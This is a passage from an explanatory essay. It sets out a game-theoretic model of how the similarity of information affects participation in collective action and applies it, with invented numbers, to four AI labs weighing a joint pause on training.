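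Similarity enters both conditions only through π(x), so Basak and colleagues can sort settings into two kinds without knowing anything about the signals. In an encouragement environment, Λ<sub>both</sub> is larger than Λ<sub>own</sub>, so a person who joins is more likely to be pivotal if the other group joins too. In a discouragement environment, Λ<sub>own</sub> is larger, so a person who joins is less likely to be pivotal if the other group joins too. If Λ<sub>both</sub> and Λ<sub>own</sub> are equal, similarity has no effect on participation.

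Even in a discouragement environment, people don't always avoid doing what others do. Someone whose own group is staying at home always has more reason to join if the other group is likely to, because without the other group there is no protest for one more person to push over the threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that group sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with an average of 15 people. If change is worthwhile, each group has a 50 percent chance of getting bad news about the regime. Bad news makes a person 90 percent sure that change is worthwhile, and someone without it stays at home whatever the others do. The burden of joining is 4 percent of the benefit of a successful protest.

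| People needed | Chance of being pivotal if both groups join | Chance of being pivotal if only one's own group joins | People with bad news will join if the chance that the other group has it too is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7.3% | 0.02% | at least 61% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 10.2% | at most 57% |

If the signals are independent, the chance that the other group has bad news too is 50 percent. People then join the protest that needs 16 participants but not the one that needs 31. If both groups always get the same news, they join the protest that needs 31 but no longer all join the one that needs 16.

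### Theorem 1: similarity helps when many must join

Basak and colleagues' first theorem proves that, in encouragement environments, the largest expected participation in any equilibrium rises or stays the same when the groups' signals become more similar, in the sense of being more concentrated along the diagonal. Expected participation is the average number of people who join when change is worthwhile.

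For any fixed plan, average participation doesn't depend on similarity. If people join after bad news and each group gets bad news half the time, half the population joins on average, whether the groups get bad news together or separately. So similarity can change average participation only by changing which plans are equilibria.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that both groups follow the same plan in the equilibrium with the most participation. Suppose instead that the two groups join after different signals. Now let both groups join after any signal on which either joined before. In an encouragement environment, this wider participation gives everyone who was already joining more reason to do so. It may also make some people who weren't joining want to join. We add their signals to the plan and repeat until nobody else wants to join. Since the number of signals is finite, the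 process ends, and it ends at an equilibrium with more participation than the one we assumed had the most.

As in games without free-riding, the second step is that more similar signals give nobody a reason to leave the plan. This holds here because, in an encouragement environment, everyone has more reason to join if the other group does. The old plan is still an equilibrium, and there may now be a larger one.

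### Theorem 2 and Condition M

In a discouragement environment, the second step fails. People who are joining still become more confident that the other group is joining, but they take this as a sign that the protest can succeed without them. Some may then prefer to stay at home, and the plan fails.

This alone doesn't prove that participation falls, because greater similarity could also make some larger plan possible. Theorem 2 therefore requires an extra assumption, Condition M, about why every larger plan failed before the signals became more similar. Each must have failed for at least one of two reasons:

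- After some signal on which both groups join, the people joining would rather stay at home.
- After some signal on which only one group joins, people in the other group would rather join as well.

More similar signals make both problems worse, so a plan that failed for either reason still fails. Therefore, under Condition M, making signals more similar in a discouragement environment can lower the largest equilibrium participation but can't raise it.

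A larger plan can also fail in a third way, which Condition M addresses. After a signal on which neither group joins, people might want to join anyway because they expect the other group to have seen a worse signal. Greater similarity reduces this temptation because they think it more likely that the other group saw the same signal. A plan that failed only for this reason can then become an equilibrium.

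Basak and colleagues' draft gives an example of this. The two groups again average 15 people, and the protest needs 21. Weak evidence makes a person 29 percent sure that change is worthwhile, medium evidence 46 percent and strong evidence 90 percent. When change is worthwhile, a group sees weak evidence 25 percent of the time, medium 30 percent and strong 45 percent. Joining lowers a person's payoff by 0.9 percent of the benefit.

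| Signals | Who joins in the largest equilibrium | Average turnout if change is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Those with strong evidence | 13.5 |
| Slightly more similar | Those with medium or strong evidence | 22.5 |
| Identical | Those with strong evidence | 13.5 |

With independent signals, the plan of joining after medium or strong evidence fails because people with weak evidence would want to join too. They think there is a 75 percent chance that the other group is joining, which is just enough to persuade them. But if they did join, everyone would be joining whatever the evidence, and those with weak or medium evidence would then prefer to stay out and let the others join.

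A small increase in similarity solves this. It makes the two groups slightly more likely to both see weak evidence or both see medium evidence, and slightly less likely to see one of each. People with weak evidence now put the chance that the other group is joining at 73 percent, and they stay at home. If the signals become identical, however, people with medium evidence know that the whole other group is joining, so they stop joining themselves.

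The margins in this example are small. For a person with weak evidence, the expected gain from joining falls from 0.92 to 0.90 percent of the benefit, while the cost is 0.9 percent. The example still shows that Theorem 2 needs something like Condition M.

Condition M always holds if joining after every signal that isn't hopeless is an equilibrium. A signal is hopeless if a person who saw it wouldn't join even when sure that only their own group was joining. In a discouragement environment, that is when a participant has the best chance of being pivotal. No equilibrium can have more participation than this one, so there is no larger plan that similarity could turn into an equilibrium. The protest that needs 16 people is an example when the groups' news is independent, because everyone with bad news joins and people without it never do.

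### The best degree of similarity

In an encouragement environment, someone choosing how similar the groups' information should be would get the largest protest from identical signals. In a discouragement environment, independent signals that satisfy Condition M would do at least as well as any more similar signals. If independent signals don't satisfy it, the best choice may lie between independent and identical signals, as in the example with three kinds of evidence.

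Basak and colleagues compare only signals that are independent or positively related. They note that in a discouragement environment, negatively related signals may be better still. One group would then be *less* likely to get bad news when the other has it, so the groups would tend to take turns. It is hard to see how anyone would arrange this among AI labs, except by having them test for different dangers.

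All of this assumes that nobody randomizes, and the size of the effect depends a good deal on that assumption. Suppose both groups always get the same news and the protest needs 16 people. If everyone with bad news joins, about 30 people turn up and hardly anyone is pivotal. If only one group joins, people in the other group want to join too. So if nobody randomizes, the only equilibrium is that nobody joins. If people can randomize, there is another equilibrium in which each person with bad news joins with a probability of about 69 percent. Average turnout then falls from 15 to about 10, instead of to zero.

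In the draft's short analysis of randomizing, greater similarity can still lower the largest participation in discouragement environments, but it can also raise it. People who have seen a borderline signal and are randomizing join less often if similarity makes them think the other group is less likely to be staying at home, and more often if it makes them think the other group is less likely to be joining in full. Basak and colleagues leave a complete account for later work.

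### Where the switch comes

Whether a protest is in an encouragement or a discouragement environment depends mainly on how many people it needs. Basak and colleagues prove that if one threshold gives an encouragement environment, so does every higher one, as long as raising the threshold never makes Λ<sub>both</sub> fall back below Λ<sub>own</sub> once it is above it. This is true when the threshold is known and the group sizes follow a Poisson distribution with mean N. The chance that exactly n people join is then

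$$\frac{e^{-2N}(2N)^n}{n!}\ \text{ if both groups join, and }\ \frac{e^{-N}N^n}{n!}\ \text{ if one does.}$$

A person is pivotal if the number of *other* people joining is one less than the threshold. Call that number n. Dividing one expression by the other leaves 2<sup>n</sup>e<sup>−N</sup>, which is greater than 1 when

$$n > \frac{N}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,N.$$

With two groups averaging 100 people each, the switch from a discouragement environment to an encouragement environment comes at 144.3, or about 72 percent of the 200 people expected. A protest must need at least 146 people to be in an encouragement environment, so needing a majority is not enough to make similar information helpful.

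In large groups, however, hardly anyone would join a protest when the threshold is near the switch. With two groups of 100 and a threshold of 145, a person's chance of being pivotal is about seven in a million, whether one group joins or both. With groups of 15, the chance is between 2 and 3 percent. The switch therefore matters in practice only if people lose almost nothing by joining, the groups are small, or the threshold is uncertain.

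The comparison changes if people are unsure of the threshold. In the groups of 100, the effect of similarity then depends roughly on whether the threshold is more likely to be near 200, where a person is pivotal if both groups join, or near 100, where a person is pivotal if only one group joins. If every threshold from 1 to 300 is equally likely, those probabilities are about the same and similarity makes almost no difference. For the labs, the effect of similarity would then depend less on how many of them a pause needs than on how many they think it might need.

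Basak and colleagues apply the result to press freedom. A government that controls the newspapers can make each person less sure that others have learned about an unpopular policy, even if it cannot stop people from learning about it. This uncertainty helps a strong government, which only a very large protest could bring down. A weak government that censors the press may face a larger protest, because people can no longer count on others to turn up in their place.

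### More participants, but not always more success

Participation and success can move in different directions, because similarity also changes how often the two groups join together.

Suppose people keep to the same plan while the probability that both groups join rises by α. The probability that neither joins also rises by α, and the probability that exactly one joins falls by 2α. If S<sub>both</sub> and S<sub>one</sub> are the chances of success with both groups and with one, the overall chance of success changes by

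$$\alpha\,(S_{\text{both}} - 2\,S_{\text{one}}).$$

Similarity makes success more likely under a fixed plan whenever one group alone is less than half as likely to succeed as both together. Basak and colleagues prove, for Poisson groups and a known threshold, that this always holds in an encouragement environment. The old equilibria remain equilibria in that environment, so the best achievable chance of success can't fall. Welfare can't fall either, because the average cost of joining doesn't change under a fixed plan.

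The 2024 draft has a matching result for discouragement environments. Given a version of Condition M, the best chance of success can only fall as signals become more similar. The draft states this for every threshold below the switch, which is too broad. The proof assumes that similarity makes success less likely under every fixed plan in a discouragement environment, but just below the switch, similarity makes success more likely.

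Suppose the two groups of 15 face a threshold of 21 and a cost of 1 percent of the benefit instead of 4 percent. This is a discouragement environment, but the cost is low enough that people with bad news join however similar the signals are. A worthwhile protest succeeds 28 percent of the time with independent signals and 48 percent of the time with identical signals, although average turnout is 15 either way. Identical signals help because they prevent one group from protesting alone, which almost never brings out 21 people.

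In groups of this size, similarity helps both participation and success if a protest needs 23 people or more. If it needs 15 or fewer, similarity can discourage people from joining and makes success less likely under any given plan. If it needs between 16 and 22, similarity can still discourage people from joining, but it makes success more likely if they join anyway. The draft's argument works for thresholds of 15 or fewer, and the published abstract claims only that similarity impedes sufficiently easy goals.

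The two effects can nearly cancel. When the protest needs 16 people and the burden of joining is 4 percent of the benefit, identical signals cut average turnout from 15 to about 10 if people randomize. The chance of success falls only from 47 to 44 percent, because those who join now do so at the same time. In an experiment on reporting harmful online content, *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026) also found that more participation did not always bring more success.

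Similarity also affects which protests people hear about. Basak and colleagues show that if a plan is an equilibrium at both degrees of similarity, a protest that takes place is more likely to succeed when signals are more similar. This holds in either kind of environment, because protests by only one group become rarer. Someone who counts only the protests that took place could conclude that shared information makes protest more effective, and overlook the times when nobody protested. Joint pauses could give the same impression, because a pause that no lab joins goes unreported.

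### When the threshold depends on who joins

In the main model, the threshold does not depend on what people know. But a protest may work by persuading a government that change is needed, and a pause might work the same way. The government would then decide how many participants were enough.

Basak and colleagues consider a policymaker who sees the turnout, estimates from it how likely change is to be worthwhile, and acts if the estimate is high enough. Suppose the groups' signals become more similar only when change is worthwhile. If people behave as before, a large turnout becomes stronger evidence, so the policymaker needs fewer participants to be convinced. This lower threshold makes each protest easier to win, but it can also bring back free-riding, and turnout may end up less informative than before.

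Similarity can also help here. When the policymaker is fairly hard to convince, but not too hard, independent signals may never produce a convincing enough turnout, so nobody has any reason to join. More similar signals can make a large turnout convincing and joining worthwhile.

### Inaction, better information and more than two groups

Both theorems are about the equilibrium with the most participation, but there may be many others. There is always one in which nobody acts, as Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar noted in *#change* (2023), an early version of the paper. That equilibrium exists however similar the signals are, as long as one person can't succeed alone. Labs that shared the same test results would still need some reason to believe that the others would act on them.

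The theorems also hold accuracy fixed, but in practice similarity and accuracy often change together. For example, if two groups sometimes share evidence, each learns more about both the danger and the other group. Basak and colleagues report that in an encouragement environment, information that is both more similar and more accurate can lower participation. They recover the result of Theorem 1 by adding the condition that, when change is worthwhile, the new evidence must leave at least as many people as before with estimates high enough to act on. More accurate evidence doesn't guarantee this, since it may still mislead some people who would otherwise have been worried enough to join.

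In the model, a protest at the wrong time also does no harm beyond the burden on those who join, so only the similarity of signals when change is worthwhile affects anyone's decision. If a needless pause did further damage, the labs would also have to consider how likely they were to share a false alarm.

With more than two groups, environments no longer divide cleanly into encouragement and discouragement. A person's chance of being pivotal typically rises as more groups join, then falls once more than enough have joined. Similarity makes some numbers of joining groups more likely and others less likely, and whether that helps depends on where the chance of being pivotal peaks. Basak and colleagues point out that no general measure of similarity can settle every such case.

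They have a partial result for a strict kind of similarity, in which every pattern of signals becomes less likely except those where all the groups see the same thing. More similar signals then help if a participant is most likely to be pivotal when all the groups join, but can hurt, given Condition M, if a participant is least likely to be pivotal in that case.

For four Poisson groups averaging 50 people each, this test shows that similarity helps if the protest needs at least 175 of the 200 people expected, and can hurt if it needs 109 or fewer. From 110 to 174, the answer depends on how often two or three of the groups see the same thing while the others don't. With two groups of 100 there was no such gap, since the two ranges met at about 145.

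## The theory applied to four laboratories

Four labs know how many of them there are, unlike the crowds in the protest model. Their closest match is the committee that votes on whether to raise interest rates in Basak and colleagues' 2024 draft. The public dislikes rate rises and can see how each member voted, so voting yes hurts a member. If the economy needs the rise and enough members vote for it, every member benefits. Each member interprets the data in their own way, but members with similar training tend to interpret it alike. A joint pause has the same structure, with labs as the members and holding back as the yes vote.

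### The committee test

Suppose each lab holds back exactly when it has an alarm. If the pause needs *m* labs, a lab with an alarm is pivotal when exactly *m* − 1 of the others also have one. It gains by holding back if

$$\Pr(\text{exactly } m-1 \text{ others have an alarm} \mid \text{danger, own alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\mu},$$

where *c* is again the cost as a share of the benefit, and μ is the lab's belief in the danger after its alarm.

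With more than two labs, similarity needs a new definition. It uses the chances that none, one, two and so on of the other labs have an alarm when a given lab has one in a dangerous run. Basak and colleagues call signals more similar if the chances of few other alarms fall and the chances of many rise, with a single crossover between them. They show (Proposition 4 in the draft) that the plan survives an increase in similarity if *m* − 1 is above the crossover, but may fail if *m* − 1 is at or below it. The proof is short because similarity affects only the left-hand side of the test. The result doesn't determine where the crossover falls, so finding it requires an example.

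The following numbers are invented and describe no real lab. One large training run in three is dangerous. A dangerous run sets off an alarm at each lab 70 percent of the time, and a safe run does so about 4 percent of the time. A lab whose alarm goes off therefore puts the probability of danger at 90 percent, and a lab whose alarm stays silent puts it at 13.5 percent. A lab that holds back gives up 36 percent of what a successful pause is worth, or 3.6 on the earlier scale where success is worth 10.

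A lab with an alarm therefore needs at least a 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 chance of being pivotal to justify pausing. A lab without an alarm always carries on, because even if it were sure to be pivotal, it would expect to gain only 13.5 percent of the benefit.

The table compares labs whose tests are independent with labs that all see the same evidence half the time and have independent tests otherwise.

| Labs needed for the pause | Chance of being pivotal, independent evidence | Chance of being pivotal, same evidence half the time |
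|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0135 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.0945 |
| 3 | **0.441** | 0.2205 |
| 4 | 0.343 | **0.6715** |

Only the figures in bold pass the test. With independent evidence, the labs can sustain a pause that needs three of them but not one that needs all four. If they see the same evidence half the time, they can sustain only the pause that needs all four.

### Three out of four is an easy pause

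Among the world's four leading labs, similar private information helps a joint pause only if the pause needs all four. The effect changes from hindering to helping when the number of other labs each lab needs rises from two to three. A pause that needs three of the four, which most people would call difficult, is therefore easy in the sense used here, because similar information makes each lab less willing to join it.

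This follows from how these labs share evidence. When they all see the same thing, either all of them have an alarm or none does. A lab with an alarm can rule out the second case, so sharing makes it more likely that all three others have an alarm and less likely that only some do. The same would be true of any number of labs that shared evidence this way, so a pause that needed nine of ten labs would still count as easy. In the two-group protest model, by contrast, the switch came at about 72 percent of the expected participants.

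Very little sharing is enough to produce the reversal in this example. The three-lab pause fails once the labs see the same evidence more than 9.3 percent of the time, and the four-lab pause becomes possible at 8.7 percent. These percentages are low partly because 0.441 and 0.343 were already close to 0.4.

More accurate tests can have a similar effect. If each lab's test caught 90 percent of dangers instead of 70 percent and the tests stayed independent, the chance that exactly two of the three others had an alarm would fall to 0.243. The three-lab pause would then fail even if an alarm were proof of danger. The chance that all three others had an alarm would rise to 0.729, easily enough for a four-lab pause. So if labs became less willing to join a three-lab pause after adopting a common test, either the test's accuracy or the fact that they shared it could be the cause.

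### How often the pauses succeed

Similar evidence makes a four-lab pause possible, but that pause succeeds less often than the three-lab pause it replaces. With independent evidence, at least three labs have an alarm in 65 percent of dangerous runs:

$$4(0.7)^3(0.3)+(0.7)^4 \approx 0.65.$$

With similar evidence, all four have an alarm in 47 percent:

$$\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(0.7)^4 \approx 0.47.$$

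These figures assume that the labs avoid the equilibrium in which nobody pauses.

The three-lab pause fails because each lab with an alarm now thinks the other three will probably hold back, making its own restraint unnecessary. The cause is not a lack of simultaneous alarms, since similar evidence would raise the pause's success rate from 65 to 68 percent if every lab with an alarm still held back.

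As in the protest model, the failure is less complete if labs can randomize. With similar evidence, the three-lab game has an equilibrium in which each lab with an alarm holds back with a probability of about 80 percent, and the pause succeeds in 49 percent of dangerous runs. A board is unlikely to decide on a pause at random, but the labs' doubts about one another's resolve could have much the same effect, because a lab that isn't sure the other three will act on their alarms has more reason to act on its own alarm.

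Basak and colleagues also recommend that a committee choose the lowest threshold that still gives members a reason to vote yes, because a lower threshold makes success more likely for any given pattern of votes. In the four-lab example, that threshold is three if the labs have independent evidence and four if they have similar evidence. The labs usually can't choose their threshold, since it depends on how many of them could cause the harm. But a government that promised to impose a general halt once enough labs had paused voluntarily could choose the number. A promise to act after three pauses might produce fewer pauses than a promise to act only after all four.

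### A low cost and a low threshold

If the loss from holding back is 18 percent of the benefit instead of 36, the test's threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The three-lab and four-lab pauses then both pass, whether the labs' evidence is independent or the same half the time. Similarity no longer determines which pause is possible, but it raises the chance of success from 65 to 68 percent for the three-lab pause and from 24 to 47 percent for the four-lab pause.

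Lowering the threshold instead, from four labs to three, would not help in the same way. With similar evidence and the original cost, this change would remove the only pause the labs could sustain without randomizing or agreeing on who should stay out.

The next table shows the highest cost, as a share of the benefit, at which a lab with an alarm would still hold back if the others hold back whenever they have an alarm.

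| Labs needed for the pause | Independent evidence | Same evidence half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 9% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 60% |

The full reversal therefore happens only when the cost is between 31 and 40 percent of the benefit. At 30 percent, the figure in the report's first example, the four-lab pause is already just possible with independent evidence, so similarity rules out the three-lab pause without making a new one possible. At 50 percent, similarity makes the four-lab pause possible, but the three-lab pause was already impossible with independent evidence. Anyone applying the theory to real labs would need to know roughly what a pause costs them and how many labs it needs.

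Even at a low cost of 18 percent, the three-lab pause fails once the labs see the same evidence more than about 55 percent of the time. If they always see the same evidence, it fails at any cost above zero, because a lab with an alarm knows that the other three have one too. In other models, a lower cost isn't always better. Basak and colleagues cite work by Mutluer in which a higher cost of taking part can lead to a larger protest.

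### Naming the labs that hold back

So far, all four labs have followed the same plan. With similar evidence, they can also sustain a three-lab pause if everyone knows which three are responsible for it.

Suppose labs A, B and C hold back when they have an alarm, and D always carries on. If A has an alarm, it is pivotal when B and C both have one too. The chance of that is ½ + ½(0.7)², or about 0.75, so A holds back. D would be pivotal only when exactly two of the other three have an alarm. If D has an alarm, the chance of that is 0.22, so D carries on. None of the four gains by changing its plan. The pause succeeds in 52 percent of dangerous runs, compared with 49 percent when the labs randomize, although fewer labs hold back on average.

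If the labs' evidence were independent, naming three labs would be unnecessary. Lab D would put the chance that exactly two of the others had an alarm at 0.44, which is high enough for it to join too.

Naming can also help with lower thresholds. The table shows the largest group of labs that would hold back after an alarm, if everyone knows who is in the group and nobody randomizes.

| Labs needed for the pause | Independent evidence: group size and success rate | Same evidence half the time: group size and success rate |
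|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 lab, 70% | 1 lab, 70% |
| 2 | 3 labs, 78% | 2 labs, 60% |
| 3 | 4 labs, 65% | 3 labs, 52% |
| 4 | no pause | 4 labs, 47% |

Labs with similar evidence can sustain a group just large enough for the pause to succeed. If the pause needs two or three labs, independent evidence allows the group to include one extra, which helps when another member misses the danger. Naming the group's members therefore offsets only part of the disadvantage of similar evidence in those cases.

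The two-person project shows the same tendency. In the published paper's appendix, Basak and colleagues work out when having one person do all the work produces the most effort. In the earlier numerical example with independent signals, this happens only if one person working alone succeeds between 60 and 65 percent of the time. With identical signals, the range widens to between 60 and 100 percent. The model does not determine whether that person is Abe or Bob.

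The four labs would have to settle that question, and each would rather be D. On the scale where success is worth 10, D gets an average of 5.2 in a dangerous run, while A, B and C, the three named labs, get 2.7 each. All four prefer this to no pause, which gives them 0. The named labs even do better than they would in a pause that needed all four, which gives each lab 2.2.

A lab might accept being named if it believed that its refusal would end the pause. But with four labs and three places, there is always one substitute. If A refuses and the others believe it, D does better by taking A's place than by letting the pause fail. So the first lab to convince the others that it will never stop gets to carry on, but if two labs try this, there is no pause.

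The labs could take turns, so that each stays out of one pause in four. Each would then average 3.3 in a dangerous run. But the labs that hold back first would have to trust the others to do so later, and the lab left out of the first pause might use the time to get too far ahead to care about the arrangement. The lab left out could instead pay each of the others about 0.6, which would leave all four equally well off. The agreement could also name the labs that lose least by stopping. A lab that already has its own reasons to stop, as Anthropic did, would presumably be easier to persuade.

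The labs would probably find it difficult to draw up the list themselves because of the antitrust problem Felstead raised. A government could draw it up, but it would have to explain why one company was exempt.

The model also treats the labs as interchangeable, which they are not for some dangers. If the risk comes from the most capable AI system, leaving out the lab that is training it defeats the purpose of the pause. The obvious lab to leave out is one too far behind to cause the harm, but the pause then needs all three of the others, so it is not an easy one.

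### When the labs share a blind spot

In the example so far, the labs either see exactly the same evidence or run independent tests. Their information could also be similar because some dangers are harder to detect than others, whichever lab is looking. If all the labs use similar methods, perhaps because they rely on the same outside evaluators, a danger that those methods are bad at detecting will be hard for every lab to find, though one of them may still find it by chance.

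To model this, suppose that all four labs have the same chance of detecting the danger in a given run, but that this chance varies from run to run. The chance follows a beta distribution with parameters 1.4 and 0.6, so its average is still 70 percent. It is above 90 percent in about three out of ten dangerous runs and below 30 percent in about one out of ten. Given the chance for a run, the labs' tests are independent, so the number of alarms follows a beta-binomial distribution.

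A lab with an alarm learns that this danger is probably one of the easier ones to detect. Its beliefs about the detection rate shift to a beta distribution with parameters 2.4 and 0.6, and the chance that none of the other three has an alarm is

$$\frac{0.6\times1.6\times2.6}{3\times4\times5}=0.0416.$$

With independent tests at a fixed 70 percent, the chance that a lab with an alarm was the only one was 0.027. That chance is now higher, even though the labs' information has become more similar.

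In the middle column of the next table, labs see the same evidence a third of the time. This makes the comparison with the last column fair, because in both columns a lab with an alarm thinks there is an 80 percent chance that any given other lab has one too.

| Other labs with an alarm | Independent evidence | Same evidence a third of the time | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
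| One | 0.189 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| Two | 0.441 | 0.294 | 0.245 |
| Three | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.598 |

Any two labs are equally similar in the last two columns, but the columns differ in how a lone alarm can arise. When labs see exactly the same evidence, they can all miss the danger, but one lab can't catch it alone. When a danger is merely hard to detect, one lab catches it alone fairly often. Exactly one lab has an alarm in 12 percent of dangerous runs with the shared blind spot, compared with 8 percent with independent evidence.

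The rule that similarity discourages the easiest pauses therefore fails at the lowest threshold. If one lab holding back is enough, the blind spot gives a lab with an alarm more reason to act, because it is more likely to be the only lab to have noticed. The committee result doesn't apply because the chances rise, fall and then rise again, instead of crossing over once. The shift also fails the stronger test of similarity in Basak and colleagues' companion paper, because the chance that at least one other lab has an alarm drops from 97.3 to 95.8 percent.

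This exception has little practical effect in the example. A lab with an alarm would change its decision only if the loss from holding back were between 2.4 and 3.7 percent of the benefit. When the loss is that small, labs *without* an alarm might also hold back. With the blind spot, a lab without an alarm thinks that if the run is dangerous, there is a 25 percent chance that all the others have missed the danger too. It would therefore want to hold back as a precaution if the loss were below about 3.4 percent of the benefit. With independent tests, it would do so only if the loss were below 0.4 percent.

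At the higher thresholds, the blind spot has much the same effect as shared evidence did. The three-lab pause fails the test of 0.4, but the four-lab pause passes it and succeeds in 42 percent of dangerous runs.

Even this result depends on how good the tests are. Suppose each lab catches only 30 percent of dangers on average, with the same degree of similarity (parameters 0.6 and 1.4). The blind spot then raises the chance that exactly two of the three others have an alarm from 0.19 to 0.29. Three out of four is then on the hard side of the crossover, so similar information makes a lab more willing to join. With poor tests, a lab with an alarm has more reason to worry that too few others have noticed the danger than to expect the others to manage without it.

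## Racing advantages and false alarms

The four-lab numbers so far are based on the assumptions that a successful pause is worth as much to a lab that kept training as to one that joined, and that a pause before a safe run does no harm beyond the time the participants lose. These assumptions suit a protest better than an AI race. The supplemental appendix to *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* relaxes both for two groups, and its formulas carry over to four labs.

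### When joining and staying out pay differently

A successful pause is worth *u* to a lab that pauses and *v* to one that does not. *u* might be higher because the labs that pause share safety findings, or *v* might be higher because the other labs make progress while their rivals wait.

Suppose again that each lab holds back exactly when it has an alarm, and that the pause needs *m* labs. In a dangerous run, a lab that holds back gets *u* if at least *m* − 1 others have an alarm. A lab that carries on gets *v*, but only if at least *m* others do. A lab with an alarm therefore holds back if

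$$\mu\big[u\,P(\text{at least } m-1 \text{ others}) \;-\; v\,P(\text{at least } m \text{ others})\big] \;\ge\; c,$$

where both probabilities are for a dangerous run in which the lab itself has an alarm. If *u* and *v* are both 1, the bracket is the chance that exactly *m* − 1 others have an alarm, which is the committee test.

If *v* is 0, free-riding disappears, as in the global games. Basak and colleagues prove that the largest equilibrium participation of two groups then can't fall when their signals become more similar in the dangerous state. The same is true of four labs that sometimes see exactly the same evidence. (The shared blind spot is a small exception when the pause needs two labs, because it slightly lowers the chance that at least one other lab has an alarm.)

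For values of *v* in between, similarity pulls in two directions, and the appendix separates them. The change in the bracket is

$$(u-v)\times(\text{change in the chance of success if the lab joins}) \;+\; v\times(\text{change in the chance of being pivotal}).$$

In the three-lab pause with *u* = 1, seeing the same evidence half the time instead of never raises a joining lab's chance of success from 78 to 89 percent and lowers its chance of being pivotal from 44 to 22 percent. The two effects sum to 0.108(1 − *v*) − 0.2205*v*, which is positive only if *v* is below about 0.33. So similar evidence makes a lab more willing to join this pause only if outsiders get less than about a third of what participants get.

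| Labs needed for the pause | Similar evidence makes holding back more attractive if *v* is |
|---|---|
| 1 | never, unless *v* is 0 or less |
| 2 | below 0.125 |
| 3 | below 0.33 |
| 4 | anything |

These limits don't depend on how often the labs see the same evidence. They do depend on how good the tests are.

A pause can become less attractive without ending. At the earlier cost, the bracket must be at least 0.4 for the pause to hold. With independent evidence, the three-lab pause survives until *v* reaches 1.12, but when the labs have the same evidence half the time, it survives only until *v* reaches 0.73. A modest penalty for staying out, such as losing access to the other labs' safety findings, could therefore restore the three-lab pause in the original example, where *v* was 1 and similar evidence ruled it out.

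### When the labs outside gain ground

If a lab that keeps training pulls ahead of rivals that have stopped, *v* is greater than *u*. Basak and colleagues state their results for *v* no greater than *u*, but the same formula also covers this case. The first term turns negative, because a greater chance that the pause succeeds is now a greater chance that a lab that paused would have gained more by continuing to train.

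This can make similarity hinder a pause where it used to help. In the earlier example with poor tests, a shared blind spot made labs more willing to join a three-lab pause. It still does for *v* up to about 1.46. But when *v* is 2, the blind spot cuts the bracket from 0.16 to 0.04, so a pause that labs would have joined at a low cost becomes nearly worthless to them.

A *v* above *u* doesn't by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that knows exactly two others are holding back still gains by joining them, because without a third lab there is no pause to exploit. A higher *v* increases the reward for being the fourth lab, which can race while the other three hold back.

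Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of reward. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for their position in the race and their history with rivals.

The racing advantage also makes it harder to use the earlier solution of naming the labs responsible for a pause. If everyone knows that labs A, B and C are responsible for a three-lab pause, *v* does not affect their decisions, because the pause fails if any of them refuses. But *v* does affect which labs agree to be named. If success is worth 10 to a participant and *v* is 1.5 times *u*, lab D's average payoff in a dangerous run rises from 5.2 to 7.8, while each named lab's stays at 2.7.

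### Why unanimity is different

When the pause needs all four labs, *v* drops out of the condition because the pause fails if any lab stays out. Similar evidence then helps, however tempting it would be to race ahead of three rivals who had stopped for good.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

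Amodei's reservation points to a gap in the argument. One refusal ends a four-lab pause, but the other three labs may stand idle for weeks before they find out. Suppose a lab that carries on while the other three hold back gains a lead worth *r* before they notice. The bracket for a four-lab pause then becomes (1 − *r*) times the chance that the other three all have an alarm. If the labs have the same evidence half the time, that chance is 0.67, so the pause fails once *r* is above about 0.4. If *r* is above 0.6, a lab would carry on even if it were certain that the other three were holding back. In that case the labs do face a prisoner's dilemma, which more similar information cannot resolve.

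Unanimity therefore protects a pause from free-riding but not from secret training. Its value depends on how quickly each lab can tell whether the others have stopped.

### Alarms before safe runs

A needless pause could do real harm, for instance by delaying a medical advance or handing the lead to a less careful developer. Basak and colleagues consider this by letting a successful protest cost everyone 1 when change is *not* worthwhile, including those who stayed at home. For the labs, with *u* and *v* back at 1, the condition for holding back after an alarm becomes

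$$\mu\,P_{\text{dangerous}}(\text{pivotal}) \;-\; (1-\mu)\,P_{\text{safe}}(\text{pivotal}) \;\ge\; c.$$

A lab now has to consider the effect of pausing on a false alarm. When the pause needs all four labs, the lab's choice matters in a safe run only if the other three have false alarms too. The more often false alarms coincide, the more likely the lab is to cause an unnecessary pause.

The appendix proves the general version for two groups that follow the same plan. More similar signals in the *safe* state can only lower the largest equilibrium participation in an encouragement environment and can only raise it in a discouragement environment, the reverse of their effects in the dangerous state. The proof assumes that people whose signals lead them to stay home would not want to join under any larger plan, so only the participants' incentives matter.

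False alarms made little difference to the original four-lab example because they were rare. At a rate of 4 percent, even sharing half of them would lower the left-hand side by at most about 0.05 for a lab with an alarm, and a four-lab pause with similar evidence would still pass easily. Suppose instead that a safe run sets off an alarm at each lab 30 percent of the time, that a dangerous run still does so 70 percent of the time, and that safe and dangerous runs are equally common. A lab with an alarm then puts the probability of danger at 70 percent. The loss from holding back is still 0.36.

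| Value of holding back in a four-lab pause | Independent false alarms | Same false alarms half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent true alarms | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Same true alarms half the time | **0.46** | 0.32 |

Only the figure in bold exceeds 0.36. The labs can sustain the pause if they often see the same true alarms but get their false alarms separately. The pause fails if they also see the same false alarms more than about 35 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the value falls to 0.32.

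Making both kinds of alarm more similar still raises the value from 0.23 to 0.32. If the cost were 0.3, that increase would make the pause possible. So the similarity of false alarms takes away more than half of the benefit of similar evidence here, but not all of it.

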